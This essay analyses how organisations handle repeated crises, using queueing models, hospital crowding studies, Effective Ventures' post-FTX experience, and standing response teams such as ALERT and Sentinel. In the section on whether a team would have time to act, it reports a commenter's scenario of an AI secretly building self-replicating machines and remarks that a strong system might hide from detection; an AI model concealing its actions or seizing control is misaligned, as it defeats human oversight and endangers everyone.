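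This follows from the average number of unfinished crises, including the one the team is working on. In the long run, the number must rise from n to n + 1 as often as it falls from n + 1 to n. The team therefore has n + 1 unfinished crises u times as often as it has n, so the average number is u/(1 − u), as in *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013). A new crisis has to wait for all of them, at d weeks each on average. Even the one under way needs another d weeks on average, because a long crisis is more likely than a short one to be in progress when the next arrives.

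Suppose crises take six weeks each on average. Four a year take up 24 of the 52 weeks, so u is 46%.

| Crises a year | Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46% | 5 weeks |
| 5 | 58% | 8 weeks |
| 6 | 69% | 14 weeks |
| 7 | 81% | 25 weeks |
| 8 | 92% | 72 weeks |

A fifth crisis in a year adds three weeks to the wait, and an eighth adds 47 weeks. At nine a year, the team has more work than time, and the queue grows without limit. In this model, going from 80% busy to 90% busy more than doubles the wait, but managers often assume it is only a little worse, according to *Queue Nonlinearity* (2026).

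The chance that the team is already busy when a new crisis arrives is 46% with four crises a year and 81% with seven. The chance that the new crisis has to wait more than 12 weeks rises from 16% to 55%, according to the formula in *The Modelling of Random Phenomena* (2015).

The waits happen because the timing and length of crises are irregular. If a crisis arrived exactly every seven and a half weeks and lasted exactly six, none would have to wait. USENIX's *Queues and You* explains that variation in either arrivals or durations can cause a queue even when there is enough capacity for the work. Forty-two weeks of crises in a 52-week year leave ten spare weeks, but many of those will fall when nothing is happening.

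### Real crises cannot wait

The model's biggest omission is that most crises can't wait. A hospital that has lost its computers needs help today. In practice, a busy team starts on the new crisis anyway, takes people from the organisation's main work, or neglects something. So the 25 weeks indicate how much pressure the team is under, and few organisations would see a real queue that long.

The organisation could instead start on every crisis immediately. If each still took six weeks, it would be handling two or more at once for about 29 days a year at four crises a year, and about 71 days at seven. Overlapping crises would probably each take longer than six weeks, which would cause more overlaps.

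The other simplifications matter less. If every crisis lasted exactly six weeks, the average waits would halve. A team that starts the year with no backlog would take a long time to reach a 25-week average. Clustering lengthens waits, because several crises may arrive together after a quiet year.

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence on what happens to people when spare capacity runs out. *Stress on the Ward* (Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes, 2013) studied 82,280 seriously ill patients in 83 German hospitals. The share of beds in use had no noticeable effect on deaths until it reached about 92.5%, after which deaths rose quickly. About 17% of the patients experienced crowding above that level in their first week, and this crowding accounted for one in seven of their deaths.

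Kuntz and colleagues explain the sudden change by the ways a hospital absorbs extra work. It can fill empty beds, pay for overtime or cancel planned operations, and its doctors and nurses will work harder for a while. These measures hide the strain, so results look normal until there are no beds, temporary staff or energy left. Staff then start to cut corners, and stress leads them to make more mistakes.

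Crowded hospitals also send their healthier patients home early, which leaves a sicker group behind. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but such corrections are never certain. The 92.5% figure also does not carry over to an office, since the risky level differed even between hospitals in *The effect of time-varying capacity utilization on 14-day in-hospital mortality*, a study of 102 Swiss hospitals.

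It's safer to look for early signs of strain. On hospital wards, these include missed observations, late calls for help and poor coordination, according to *Patients and staff perspectives on hospital ward strain*. In an office, they might include unanswered messages from partners, or two people each assuming the other is calling the lawyer.

### Four ways to reduce the strain

Under the model, an organisation could avoid being overwhelmed by taking on fewer crises, finishing each one sooner, or adding capacity. The table starts from seven crises a year at six weeks each.

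| Change | Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 25 weeks |
| Decline one crisis in three | 54% | 7 weeks |
| Finish each in four weeks instead of six | 54% | 5 weeks |
| Add a second team of the same size | 40% | 1 week |

Shortening each response by a given proportion helps slightly more than declining that proportion of crises, because a new crisis also spends less time waiting for each one ahead of it. The second team must be extra people. If the organisation split its existing team in half and each half took twice as long, the average crisis would end about three weeks later than with a single team.

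The fourth remedy is to protect the main work, so that staff who are not needed in a crisis can carry on without interruption. This reduces how much work is lost during a crisis, though it doesn't make the crisis shorter.

The crises that began with the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 show what can happen when an organisation has prepared none of these. FTX's founder had been a major donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Effective Ventures (EV), a pair of British and American charities that housed many of the movement's projects, then had to reach a settlement with FTX's estate and answer an inquiry by the British charity regulator.

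Nicole Ross was on the board of EV's American charity and headed the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of EV's projects. Her *Crisis Boot Camp* (2023) describes more than seven months of handling crises. Zach Robinson, who became chief executive of the American charity in January 2023, later gave a longer account in *EA organizations often underrate experience relative to “intelligence” and “value alignment”*. Both accounts are insiders' recollections of the same events, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of which remedies work.

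### Deciding which crises to take on

An organisation needs written criteria, because people find it hard to refuse a crisis once everyone around them is talking about it. Consider an invented charity of 20 people that advises 60 hospitals on using software safely. Its main work this spring is a safety guide, due in June. In January, the staff agreed to take on a crisis only if it meets all of these conditions:

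- It threatens the charity's own staff, money or legal position, or puts patients at serious risk.
- The charity can do something useful that nobody better placed is already doing.
- Acting this month would achieve much more than acting in three months.

On 1 March, criminals use AI to exploit a flaw in appointment software, and nine of the hospitals lose their bookings. The national cyber agency is removing the intruders, but nobody is helping the hospitals run their clinics in the meantime. The charity knows the software and the staff, so it provides that help.

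Two days later, a television programme accuses schools of letting AI mark exams, and journalists ring the charity for comment. Several employees want to respond. Exam marking doesn't threaten the charity or any patients, so the director declines to comment within an hour and gives the journalists another organisation's number.

Strict criteria are also risky, because a crisis that looks like somebody else's problem may grow. The charity could have one person spend an hour a week checking on the doubtful cases. It could also decide in advance what would make it reconsider, such as a second hospital reporting the same fault. Broader criteria would catch more crises early but would soon bring back the overload.

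People also have reasons to join a crisis response that have little to do with being useful. A reader commenting on an essay by Anna Salamon, who has long trained people working on AI risk, admitted to finding emergencies attractive because every move seems forced and nobody has to weigh difficult trade-offs. The reader also noticed that calling something an emergency is an effective way to get attention, and concluded that real emergencies are rarer than they seem.

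### Who decides what

Each crisis needs one named lead, a deputy who can take over while the lead sleeps, and a list of decisions they can make alone. At the charity, Leila, the operations manager, leads the response to the attack. She can spend £20,000 and call in anyone on the reserve list. The director approves public statements. The board has a say only if a decision could close the charity or break the law.

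Ross gives a similar example for urgent budget questions. One person writes a proposal, a second gives legal advice, a third explains what the organisation did before, and two others decide, having agreed what to do if they disagree. She writes that such systems can waste time, but working without them sometimes leads to worse confusion later.

At EV, the boards were originally the main decision-makers. Hiring two chief executives cut the number of people who had to agree from seven to two, which Robinson considers a clear improvement. Ross has since said that she wishes she'd had clearer rules about when to bring a problem to the whole board, and that she now values policies agreed in advance more.

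American fire agencies developed the Incident Command System in the 1970s, after struggling to work together during large wildfires in California. A single commander sets the objectives, and separate sections handle operations, planning, supplies and finance. Each supervisor should manage about five people. The commander opens a section only when it is needed, and formally hands over command at the end of a shift.

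Research on the Incident Command System is mostly observational. Bigley and Roberts (2001) studied a large fire department and thought the system worked because commanders could quickly build up or dismantle the structure and crews could improvise within agreed limits. Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006) examined nine disasters and were less enthusiastic, finding that the system worked best when responders already belonged to the same professional community and were familiar with the tasks.

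A small charity facing its first cyberattack can sensibly copy firefighters' use of a single lead, a limit on the number of people per supervisor, and a formal handover, which all take little effort to adopt. Copying the full set of sections would give a staff of 20 a great deal of paperwork, and they would still lack the practice that firefighters have.

A lead with clear authority can also make it harder for others to object. Ross observes that many people under stress want someone to tell them what to do, so a lead may mistake obedience for agreement. She suggests that people say so when they are going along with a decision without having thought about it. The lead can also present a plan as a question and ask someone outside the crisis to check the reasoning.

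### Keeping the main work going

The charity assigns four people to respond to the attack full-time, and the other 16 continue their normal work. Otherwise, all 20 would probably follow the crisis on the office chat and attend meetings about it. If each lost only a fifth of the week this way, the crisis would take as much staff time as four full-time responders, and work on the guide would suffer too.

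An organisation also needs replacements for managers who leave their normal work to handle a crisis. When Ross moved to board work after FTX's collapse, her colleague Chana Messinger became interim head of the community health team. Under such an arrangement, the team loses its usual leader for months, but someone is still clearly responsible for its normal work.

A crisis can also create more work than the original problem does. Robinson spent surprisingly little of his time on matters directly connected to FTX. He spent much of it finding board members and executives, and working on legal and financial policies that EV should already have had. A lead should therefore separate work that must happen now from reforms that the normal team can take on later, because otherwise a six-week crisis can easily last two years.

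On 22 March, the charity's largest donor, an investor in AI companies, suspends its payments after a crash in their share prices. This donor provides 35% of the charity's income, so the crisis meets the first condition. It also meets the others, because nobody else can rescue the budget and the money is already running out. Tom, the finance manager, leads a separate group of three.

The charity had decided beforehand that no more than eight people could work on crises at once. It had also listed the work it would drop first: a conference talk, the newsletter and an office move. If a third crisis needed four people, the director would have to find outside help or stop one of the other two responses. Without a limit, each new crisis would look more urgent than the guide, and the charity would never publish it.

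EV's boards eventually decided to turn all its projects into independent organisations, partly so that one project's legal or financial trouble would no longer threaten the others. Robinson admits that this leaves small projects with the burden of running their own operations.

### Crisis levels and when to lower them

A crisis is rarely equally intense throughout. Ross compares it to a tsunami, with several waves and lulls between them. As she had expected, people were slow to realise that the first wave had arrived. She was more surprised that they kept reacting late afterwards, working at full intensity into a lull and then being slow to notice the next wave.

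A lull can also lead people to stop crisis work too early. In early 2023, a member of EV's crisis team left because things had gone quiet and they assumed the work was over. Robinson recalls that several new problems arose almost immediately.

Ross suggests that teams use agreed levels, such as red and yellow, to tell one another how intense things are. These help more if each has a condition for leaving it, because otherwise nobody wants to be the person who declares the danger over. The charity uses three:

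| Level | Meaning | Staff | Condition for moving down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Serious harm possible within days | Three or four full-time | No new harm for five working days |
| Amber | Important work remains, but a day's delay does little damage | Two, in normal hours | Every remaining task belongs to a normal team |
| Green | Watching for a new wave | One, for an hour a week | Nothing new for 90 days |

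By 19 March, all nine hospitals have their bookings back and five working days have passed without a new victim. Leila lowers the level to amber, and two of her group go back to working on the guide but remain on the reserve list. On 31 March, four more hospitals lose their bookings. Under the rules, any new victim means red, so the two people rejoin the crisis work the same afternoon. Including Tom's group, seven people are now working on crises, one below the limit.

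Leila's group at first assumes that the four hospitals never installed the software fix. In Ross's view, people under pressure seldom keep more than one or two explanations in mind, even when they claim to. She recommends writing several down and asking whether it would be surprising if none were true. The group adds stolen passwords, a second flaw and an unrelated fault to its list. With one phone call, it learns that a hospital had installed the fix, so it doesn't spend the day urging everyone to install it again.

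### People and money on call

Extra help is most useful early, but people tend to ask for it late. Ross describes how a team can fall so far behind that it feels it can't spare the time even to explain the work to a newcomer. At EV, some people argued against hiring because nobody had time to recruit or train anyone. Robinson now thinks they should have left some urgent problems unsolved for a while to make time for hiring.

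Extra help can soon save a team more time than it takes to arrange. Suppose a newcomer takes 15 hours of the team's time to recruit and train, and then saves it 20 hours a week. The team recovers its time within the newcomer's first week of useful work. Even if training took 60 hours, the team would recover that time in three weeks, and many crises last longer than that. The argument against hiring is sound only if the crisis is about to end, and Ross and Robinson both found that people are bad at judging this.

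The charity has arranged its help in advance. Two of its 20 employees form a reserve and spend quiet periods on work they can drop at an hour's notice. Three former employees have agreed to give two weeks each if asked. A lawyer and an accountant already know the organisation, and it has set aside £60,000 for emergencies. EV had to choose some of its lawyers under time pressure. Robinson reports that their quality varied a lot and that urgent advice cost more.

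Outside experts don't always do better than the organisation's own people. A commenter on Robinson's account, who had wanted EV to hire more outside experts, went through its major problems to support that view and found that the experts had done better in some and worse in about as many others. Ross also found that expertise had both benefits and drawbacks, but she especially valued lawyers who would estimate how likely a risk was instead of simply advising against taking it.

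Hospital data support temporary help over permanent capacity. Kuntz and colleagues estimate that hospitals could save the same number of lives for 43% less money if they brought in extra staff only when crowding became dangerous. If nearby hospitals shared their capacity, they could also avoid about 34% of the deaths caused by crowding. Charities could similarly agree to lend one another staff, which would help with a cyberattack on one charity but not with a financial crash that hit all of them.

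### Does reserve capacity waste scarce staff?

Many small organisations would object that they can't spare two people in twenty. How much work an organisation would lose depends on what those two people do between crises and how much disruption they prevent.

Suppose the charity's two reserve staff do useful but interruptible work, such as updating old guides, and that this is worth 60% as much as normal work. Together they have 104 person-weeks a year. In a six-week crisis they contribute 12 of these. If the charity had no reserve, it would have to take two people away from work it had promised to finish, and we assume that delays would cost their colleagues another 12 person-weeks. With N crises a year, the reserve is worth having if

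12N > 0.4 × (104 − 12N).

The left side is the disruption avoided, and the right side is the value lost while the reserve staff do less important work. The two are equal at about 2.5 crises a year. With four crises, the reserve prevents 48 person-weeks of disruption but loses about 22 person-weeks of value. With one, it prevents 12 and loses about 37, so the charity would do better to give both reserve staff normal jobs.

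The break-even point depends on the assumptions. If the reserve staff sat idle, it would rise to 4.3 crises a year. If colleagues lost only four person-weeks when two people were taken away, it would be 4.7. The calculation also ignores overlapping crises, which the same two people couldn't handle at once, and the possibility that a reserve saves the organisation from closing. Nobody appears to have measured these quantities for small organisations, so each would have to estimate its own from past interruptions.

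A reserve can also disappear without anyone deciding to abolish it. Managers interviewed for *Solutions for improved hospital-wide patient flows* said that whenever they added beds or staff, ordinary work quickly took up the extra capacity. They also said that very high utilisation slowed patients' movement through the whole hospital, so it treated fewer of them. The charity therefore lets only the director assign reserve staff to work with a deadline, and counts each exception.

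Swedish guidelines apply the same principle to hospital beds. They aim for 85% occupancy in unplanned care and 95% in planned care, according to *Influence of bed occupancy and patient characteristics on bedspacing practices*, though experts dispute the ideal figure. An organisation whose work is mostly predictable needs less spare capacity than one that often faces surprises. An organisation that can't justify keeping even two people in reserve can hardly justify its own specialist response team.

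### How much should an emergency change?

Salamon's essay *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (2022) is about people who put much of their normal lives on hold because they see AI risk as an emergency. She argues that how much people should change their lives depends on how long the emergency will last and how well they know what to do about it.

People can get more done for a short time by skipping sleep, exercise or time with friends, but they get less done later. This may make sense if only the next five hours matter, but someone who wants to achieve as much as possible over the next year should usually keep doing these things. Skipping them makes more sense when people know exactly what will help. If they don't, rest, curiosity and a wide range of skills are more likely to be useful than extra hours on a plan that may be wrong.

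The charity's two crises differ in how long they will take to fix and how clear the steps are. Restoring the first nine hospitals' bookings takes days, and the steps are clear, so a few late evenings are reasonable. Replacing the donor may take months, and Tom doesn't know which approach will work, so his group keeps normal hours even at red level.

Salamon applies the same test to AI risk. In 2022 she thought that the most dangerous period might come within a couple of years or after more than thirty, and that nobody had a reliable plan for it. She concluded that most people would help more by building lasting abilities than by exhausting themselves. Someone who expects the danger very soon could object that abilities built over ten years would come too late. Salamon answers that her view rests more on the lack of a reliable plan than on the dates. Her evidence is mostly personal observation,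 but the argument is sound for any long crisis that people don't know how to solve.

An organisation can get through one crisis by exhausting everyone, but it cannot do so seven times a year, because people need time to recover. If each crisis lasts six weeks and none overlap, a team that faces four in a year has 28 weeks left to rest, train and repair whatever it neglected. A team that faces seven has only ten.

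Organisations should set a firm limit on how long staff go without sleep, because tired people may be especially bad at changing course. In *Feedback Blunting* (2015), Whitney, Hinson and colleagues tested this with a task in which people learn the right responses by trial and error, and then the rules reverse. Thirteen of the 26 participants had gone 62 hours without sleep, according to WSU News' *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*. Sleep loss made it harder for them to adjust their choices to feedback.

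That resembles the slow reactions to lulls and new waves that Ross describes, though few office workers stay awake for 62 hours, and her colleagues may have been slow for other reasons. The wider evidence is also mixed. *The effects of sleep deprivation on cognitive flexibility* reviews 17 studies. Eight found that sleep loss made people less flexible, six found no such decline, and two found an improvement. Most of the six still found that sleep loss harmed other abilities, such as memory or attention.

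The studies may disagree partly because they test different skills. *Temporary amnesia from sleep loss* argues that people who lack sleep can still reason logically but are worse at using the results of earlier choices. An exhausted lead might therefore sound sensible in a meeting but fail to learn from yesterday's mistake. Ordinary short nights may have a similar effect. *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating* suggests that people who regularly sleep too little put less effort into combining feedback from several attempts.

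A short sleep doesn't fully restore decision-making after a night without sleep. In an experiment with 40 people, *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation* found that participants who had missed a night's sleep still made more errors after sleeping only three hours the next night. After eight hours, all the measures had returned to normal.

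The charity's rules follow from this evidence, although the exact numbers are a matter of judgement. Nobody makes a hard-to-reverse decision after more than 16 hours awake. If the lead goes a night without sleep, the deputy takes over until the lead has had a full night's rest. Everyone gets at least one day off a week, even at red level. At the end of December, one person at EV told Robinson that the coming weekend would include their first day off since FTX collapsed in November.

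### Reviewing the crisis afterwards

A review after a crisis is worth holding even when everyone is tired of the subject. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 sets of results in 2013 and found that debriefs improved performance by about 25% on average, with similar effects in simulations and real work. Most of the tasks were ones people would soon repeat, so a review probably helps less when the next crisis is very different.

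The charity holds its review in mid-May, ten days after the second crisis ends. Since 1 March, the two responses have used about 50 person-weeks, a quarter of the charity's total capacity, and the guide will come out three weeks late. Each lead brings a dated record of decisions and what they knew at the time, because without one people tend to judge a decision by how it turned out.

According to the records, most of the delays came from waiting for the director. Both groups needed her to approve public statements, speak to hospital managers and reassure donors, and by April they often waited two days for a reply. The eight-person limit had restricted how many people worked on crises, but not how much both crises depended on her. The charity lets Leila and Tom approve routine statements themselves and authorises a senior colleague to deal with hospital managers. It decides to test this arrangement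 in the next small crisis before relying on it in a large one.

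## Is it worth keeping a team ready for crises?

A part-time reserve team is cheap enough to be worth testing, but no such team has yet shown that it achieves more than people who organise themselves after a crisis begins. The teams discussed here would aim to change how a whole country, or the world, gets through a crisis, whereas an ordinary charity keeps staff in reserve mainly to protect its own work.

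Jan Kulveit and Gavin Leech (2022), in *Hinges and crises*, argued that people who care about the long-term future should learn to act within days or weeks. Kulveit had put AI alignment research aside for a year to work on COVID-19. Their argument has four steps:

1. Influence over the long-term future is unevenly spread. If this century is unusually important, a few years or months of it probably matter far more than the rest.
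2. Some of those periods will look eventful, and people will recognise them as crises at the time.
3. During a crisis, governments adopt policies they would normally refuse to consider.
4. People can take advantage of this only if they already have a proposal, a team of experts and the right contacts.

Many familiar ways of having influence are too slow for a crisis. One example from the discussion under *Hinges and crises* is early 2020, when writing a book or funding basic research would have come too late, as would any decision that needed 50 people from five organisations to agree.

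The first two steps are easy to accept because they are weak claims. "Some" decisive periods could mean most of them or very few. Suppose half of all decisive periods look like crises, half of those last long enough for a team to act, and officials would listen to the team in a fifth of the remaining cases. The team could then influence one decisive period in twenty, which might justify a cheap team but not an expensive one.

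### Do crises make new policies possible?

During COVID-19, for example, Western countries closed their borders completely, ordered people to stay at home for months and paid large parts of the population unconditionally. Kulveit and Leech note that many other opportunities went unused.

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents affected American policy. He calls a disaster a "focusing event" if it is sudden, rare and harmful, and officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Such events often drew Congress's attention to a problem, but attention led to new policy more readily where an organised group was ready to push for it. Scientists and engineers formed such a group for earthquakes, but there was no equivalent for hurricanes. This supports Kulveit and Leech's emphasis on preparation,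 though it also suggests that a long-established professional community may matter more than a small team with a good plan.

The American bank rescue of 2008 shows how a prepared proposal can help. That April, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, two Treasury officials, wrote a short plan called "Break the Glass" in case the banking system came close to collapse. They proposed that the government buy $500 billion of mortgage securities. Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September, and 18 days later Congress authorised $700 billion for a similar programme. The Treasury soon decided to buy shares in banks instead, which the plan had listed as an alternative. However, Kashkari and Swagel already worked for the Treasury secretary, who would use their plan, while outsiders would first have had to get him to read it.

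Having a plan ready when a crisis comes isn't always enough to get it adopted. COVID-19 made border closures acceptable, but it did little for long-term preparation. In September 2021, after the disease had killed more than 600,000 Americans, the White House proposed spending about $65 billion on vaccines, tests and other defences against future pandemics. Congress passed some smaller measures in 2022 but never provided anything close to that sum.

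One explanation is that a crisis makes people willing to act against the present danger but not the next one. Sammy Martin similarly proposed in 2020 that governments and individuals react to an imminent threat more strongly than many people expected, but don't sustain the effort once the threat recedes. A team hoping to use an AI accident to pass lasting safety laws would therefore have to work quickly, and would be more likely to succeed with measures that also help against the accident itself.

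Measures that governments adopt in a crisis can last a long time. The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the American government grew during the world wars and the Depression and shrank afterwards, but not to the size it would have been without them. Emergency laws also remained available for new uses. In 1933, Franklin Roosevelt closed the country's banks under a law passed for the First World War.

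It is hard to tell how much of this growth the crises caused, because government was also growing for other reasons. Emergency measures also don't always last. Most countries dropped their COVID-19 border closures and mask mandates, for example. But Higgs's argument implies that if a crisis team persuades a government to adopt a badly designed measure in a hurry, the country may have to live with it for decades.

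### What Epidemic Forecasting achieved

Kulveit and Leech tested their ideas with a project called Epidemic Forecasting. In early 2020, Kulveit expected academic modellers to concentrate on prestigious clients and publish forecasts that officials couldn't use. A forecast that includes a guess about whether the government will impose a lockdown doesn't tell a minister what a lockdown would achieve. According to Kulveit's *What we tried*, he spent about two weeks trying to persuade better-placed people to meet this need, then started the project with colleagues from Oxford and friends from the Czech effective altruism movement.

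The team asked skilled forecasters how many people were actually infected in a few countries, used simple models to extend the estimates to other countries, and fed the results into a large epidemic model. The team's website then showed what might happen in most countries with no restrictions, a mild response or a strong one.

The team soon received more requests than it could handle. It advised several provincial governments in Pakistan and joined a modelling group of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, but it had to turn away the health ministry of another country with more than 100 million people. The team also helped a vaccine manufacturer choose trial sites where infections would be common months later. Kulveit thinks this advice made little difference, because COVID-19 was common almost everywhere.

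The project also led to a widely read paper, *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19* (Brauner, Mindermann et al., 2020), which found that closing schools and universities together greatly reduced transmission. A stay-at-home order added little if a government had already closed schools and nonessential businesses and banned gatherings. A government could use these findings to decide which restrictions to lift first. But the team started the research in mid-March and *Science* didn't publish it until December, although a preprint came out earlier.

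The team also cut some of its most useful work to meet academic standards. It had surveyed people about how much they disliked each restriction, so that a government could weigh two weeks of closed bars against two months of masks. According to Kulveit and Leech's *How we failed*, the team removed this comparison because it gave reviewers so much to object to.

The team also had trouble receiving funding. By June 2020, it believed it could warn Western countries of new waves about three months ahead if it had another $100,000 to $500,000. It found a willing funder, but Oxford University couldn't accept the money in a way that let the team hire forecasters in time. The team then tried to receive the money through a charity, but the funder couldn't pay the charity without a long vetting process.

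Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who ran the project, and nobody seems to have measured how many deaths it prevented. How much advice helps also depends on who receives it. Kulveit separately advised the Czech government, and Czechia ended up with one of the world's highest recorded death rates. He replies that Czechia counted deaths better than its neighbours, and that it changed its health minister four times, with some ministers much less interested in outside advice than others.

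### ALERT

Kulveit and Leech concluded that the project had worked only because its core members already knew one another, and that it would have done much better if they had trained together beforehand. It had also lacked project managers. In *Case for emergency response teams* (2022), they proposed an organisation called ALERT to solve these problems before the next crisis.

ALERT would have had a very small permanent staff and 30 to 50 reservists, each at least 90% likely to be able to switch to emergency work at two days' notice. A legally registered organisation with money in the bank would be ready to hire people. One person would watch for emergencies and run a yearly exercise of one to two weeks.

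Kulveit and Leech chose reservists because the people they most wanted would have to give up too much to wait full-time for a crisis. Forty reservists each training ten days a year would use 400 working days, fewer than two full-time employees work in a year. Kulveit and Leech are less clear about when to call the reservists up: they propose a "relatively low" risk threshold in one place but write in another that the bar should be high.

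By October 2022, ALERT had some initial funding, a board and 50 candidate reservists, and was far along in hiring a director. But it never grew beyond five people and a list of contacts. One of its organisers later said the main obstacle was having to find a leader and funding at the same time, when each depended on the other. ALERT's failure shows that such a team is hard to start, but provides no evidence about how well one would work.

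### Sentinel

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had taken part in Epidemic Forecasting, revived the idea in a smaller, cheaper form called Sentinel. He and a colleague had foreseen Russia's invasion of Ukraine about two weeks in advance. *History and origins of the Sentinel project* recounts that they made about $19,000 on prediction markets but couldn't help enough people leave. Sentinel was supposed to turn such warnings into action.

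In *Sentinel Funding Memo* (2024), Sempere and his co-founder Rai Sur described two linked teams. Four forecasters searched the news for signs of a global catastrophe, using software that scanned about two million items a week. When they judged a risk high enough, they would alert ten reservists, who would look for something useful to do, such as warning powerful people or building a website.

The response team has had one partial test. Sentinel's forecasters anticipated Iranian strikes on Israel both a week and a day ahead, and some of the reservists met during and after the strikes. They took no action but learned how to assemble faster next time. The warning was of little use to them because they had no way to influence either government.

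By November 2025, Sentinel had become mainly a forecasting organisation. Sur and Sempere (2025), in *Sentinel*, reported that it had five part-time forecasters and 3,936 newsletter subscribers, and spent about $300,000 a year. Its forecasts had a Brier score of 0.178, which is better than always answering 50%, but Sur and Sempere didn't know what else to compare the score with because they hadn't selected questions by difficulty.

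Sur and Sempere had put less effort into emergency response that year because money was short. They had raised about $700,000 of a $1.6 million budget, none of it for response. The response work they wanted to fund would cost $425,000: $150,000 for someone to lead it, $130,000 for a system to alert volunteers, $100,000 to spend within a day of an emergency, and $45,000 for three drills.

### Should forecasters and responders work together?

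Some early sceptics told Sentinel to stick to forecasting and leave the response to others. Sempere and Sur replied that a team working alongside forecasters can start responding sooner, and can recruit people with the right skills as a particular danger grows. They admitted that their response team was unproven.

Experience with natural disasters supports them on one point. *Financing Early Warning Systems That Deliver and Endure*, by the Green Climate Fund's evaluation unit, finds that funders pay more attention to producing warnings than to getting people to act on them. Warnings save lives only if people receive, understand, trust and act on them.

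Still, forecasting and organising a response may be jobs for different people. A comment on behalf of ALERT suggests that some of the skills they require may be negatively correlated. A good forecaster keeps doubting her own explanation, whereas a good organiser may have to commit to a plan before she is sure it will work. Forecasters who also lead the response may be tempted to see an emergency because it would give them something to do. The most sensible arrangement is probably two groups that talk every week, with the forecasters free to say that nothing has happened. Sentinel started out close to this, although Sempere belonged to both groups.

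### Would the team have time to act?

Donald Hobson, a commenter on *Hinges and crises*, doubts that the decisive event will look like a crisis. In his scenario, a researcher has an idea, writes some code and runs it on rented computers. The resulting AI secretly designs self-replicating machines. The outside world notices nothing until about a day later, when everyone is either dead or living in a utopia, so no response team could help.

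Kulveit takes this scenario seriously but thinks it is less likely than some people do. He describes slower paths, in which companies gradually hand their decisions to AI, AI-driven persuasion destabilises politics, or an AI hacking system causes a disaster and governments react. The incidents of 2026 fit his account better than Hobson's, since the public learned of them and governments responded. But Hobson could reply that a much stronger system would hide, even though weak ones get caught. Together, the two views imply that a response team can complement technical safety work but can't replace it.

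A team could also be unready when a crisis comes. In 1998, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues combined studies of skill loss and found that people who had not practised for over a year performed much worse than they had after training. ALERT's yearly exercise might therefore be too infrequent. Reservists also change jobs, have children and lose interest. If 15% became unavailable each year and nobody replaced them, a team of 40 would have about 18 left after five years. When ALERT handed over to Sentinel, the organisers asked the candidate reservists to sign up again, and most didn't. Recruiting continuously and using the team on small emergencies would address both problems, but this costs more than keeping a list of reservists.

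### Could responders make things worse?

Bad advice can do more harm in a crisis because officials have little time to check it. Kulveit and Leech believe that forecasts by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre, probably seriously misled governments during the first wave of COVID-19. The institute had strong credentials and at least $400 million from the Gates Foundation. Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, blame failures across the field on poor data, wrong assumptions, groupthink and a lack of expertise in crucial subjects.

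Even careful work can mislead. An influential British study used "lockdown" to mean a whole package of restrictions, because its data couldn't separate their effects. Kulveit thinks this was the right choice for the modellers but may have encouraged people to think the only options were lockdown or nothing.

Sempere and Sur have great confidence in talented outsiders. Their favourite example is VaccinateCA, a group of volunteers, mostly from the technology industry, who telephoned Californian pharmacies in early 2021 to find out which had vaccines. Within days they had better information than the state. But outsiders can also overrate themselves. Many of these projects drew on an online community whose members commonly believe that it recognised the threat of covid-19 early. *Did LessWrong call covid-19 early?* disputes this. Shops in several North American cities had sold out of masks in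 January 2020, well before the earliest relevant post its writer could find on the community's main forum.

A team could reduce the danger by publishing its reasoning, asking a hostile expert to check it, and preferring tasks like VaccinateCA's, where mistakes are easy to notice and correct. Mistakes in such tasks also do less harm, since a wrong pharmacy listing wastes someone's afternoon, while a wrong forecast could lead a country to close its schools.

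### Would steady work achieve more?

VaccinateCA also weakens the case for a standing team, because its volunteers started from nothing, as did Epidemic Forecasting. A standing team deserves credit only for what it achieves beyond what improvised groups would have done anyway.

Suppose a response team costs $400,000 a year and can help in one crisis every five years, so it costs $2 million per crisis. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so the same money could save about 400 people. To match that, the team would have to save at least 400 more lives per crisis than an improvised group would. In a pandemic that kills millions, a two-week head start could plausibly be enough. If the team could help only once every 20 years, that number would rise to 1,600.

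Existing organisations can also reassign staff in a crisis. In March 2020, the research group Rethink Priorities moved five researchers to COVID-19. They found nothing better than their normal work, so four returned to it and one stayed on COVID-19 for another six months. This gave the group some of the benefits of a reserve team without a separate organisation, though its researchers had no prepared contacts or plans.

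### What record would justify the cost?

Sur and Sempere estimate that a fully funded Sentinel would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by 0.035 percentage points, with a range from 0.004 to 0.11. The top of that range is almost 30 times the bottom, and the team has never acted in a crisis that could show which end is closer to the truth. A donor should give more weight to the team's track record than to this estimate.

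The record should include every warning and false alarm, the time from each warning to the first useful action, and the decisions that changed as a result. The officials or organisations the team helped should confirm those changes, since the team has a reason to exaggerate them. Someone independent should also look for harm.

It is harder to establish what would have happened without the team. A team with more requests than it can handle could choose between equally suitable clients by lottery, then compare how quickly and how well the clients it helped and those it turned away made decisions. Epidemic Forecasting had enough requests to try this. Comparing deaths would be much less informative, because luck and government policy affect them far more than one team's advice does.

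In 2024, Sempere and Sur planned to publish three reports on real interventions within a year if they received enough money, using small emergencies if no large ones occurred. Their November 2025 account of Sentinel's record mentions no such interventions. Donors may not want to fund a response team that has no results, but the team needs money to produce them. The three drills would cost $45,000, about a tenth of the response budget, but they would mainly show how fast the team can assemble. Donors could pay for the drills first and make further funding depend on whether the team then helps in two or three real but minor emergencies, such as a regional disease outbreak or a cyberattack on a group of small hospitals. Donors should stop paying if nobody the team helped can name a decision that it improved.
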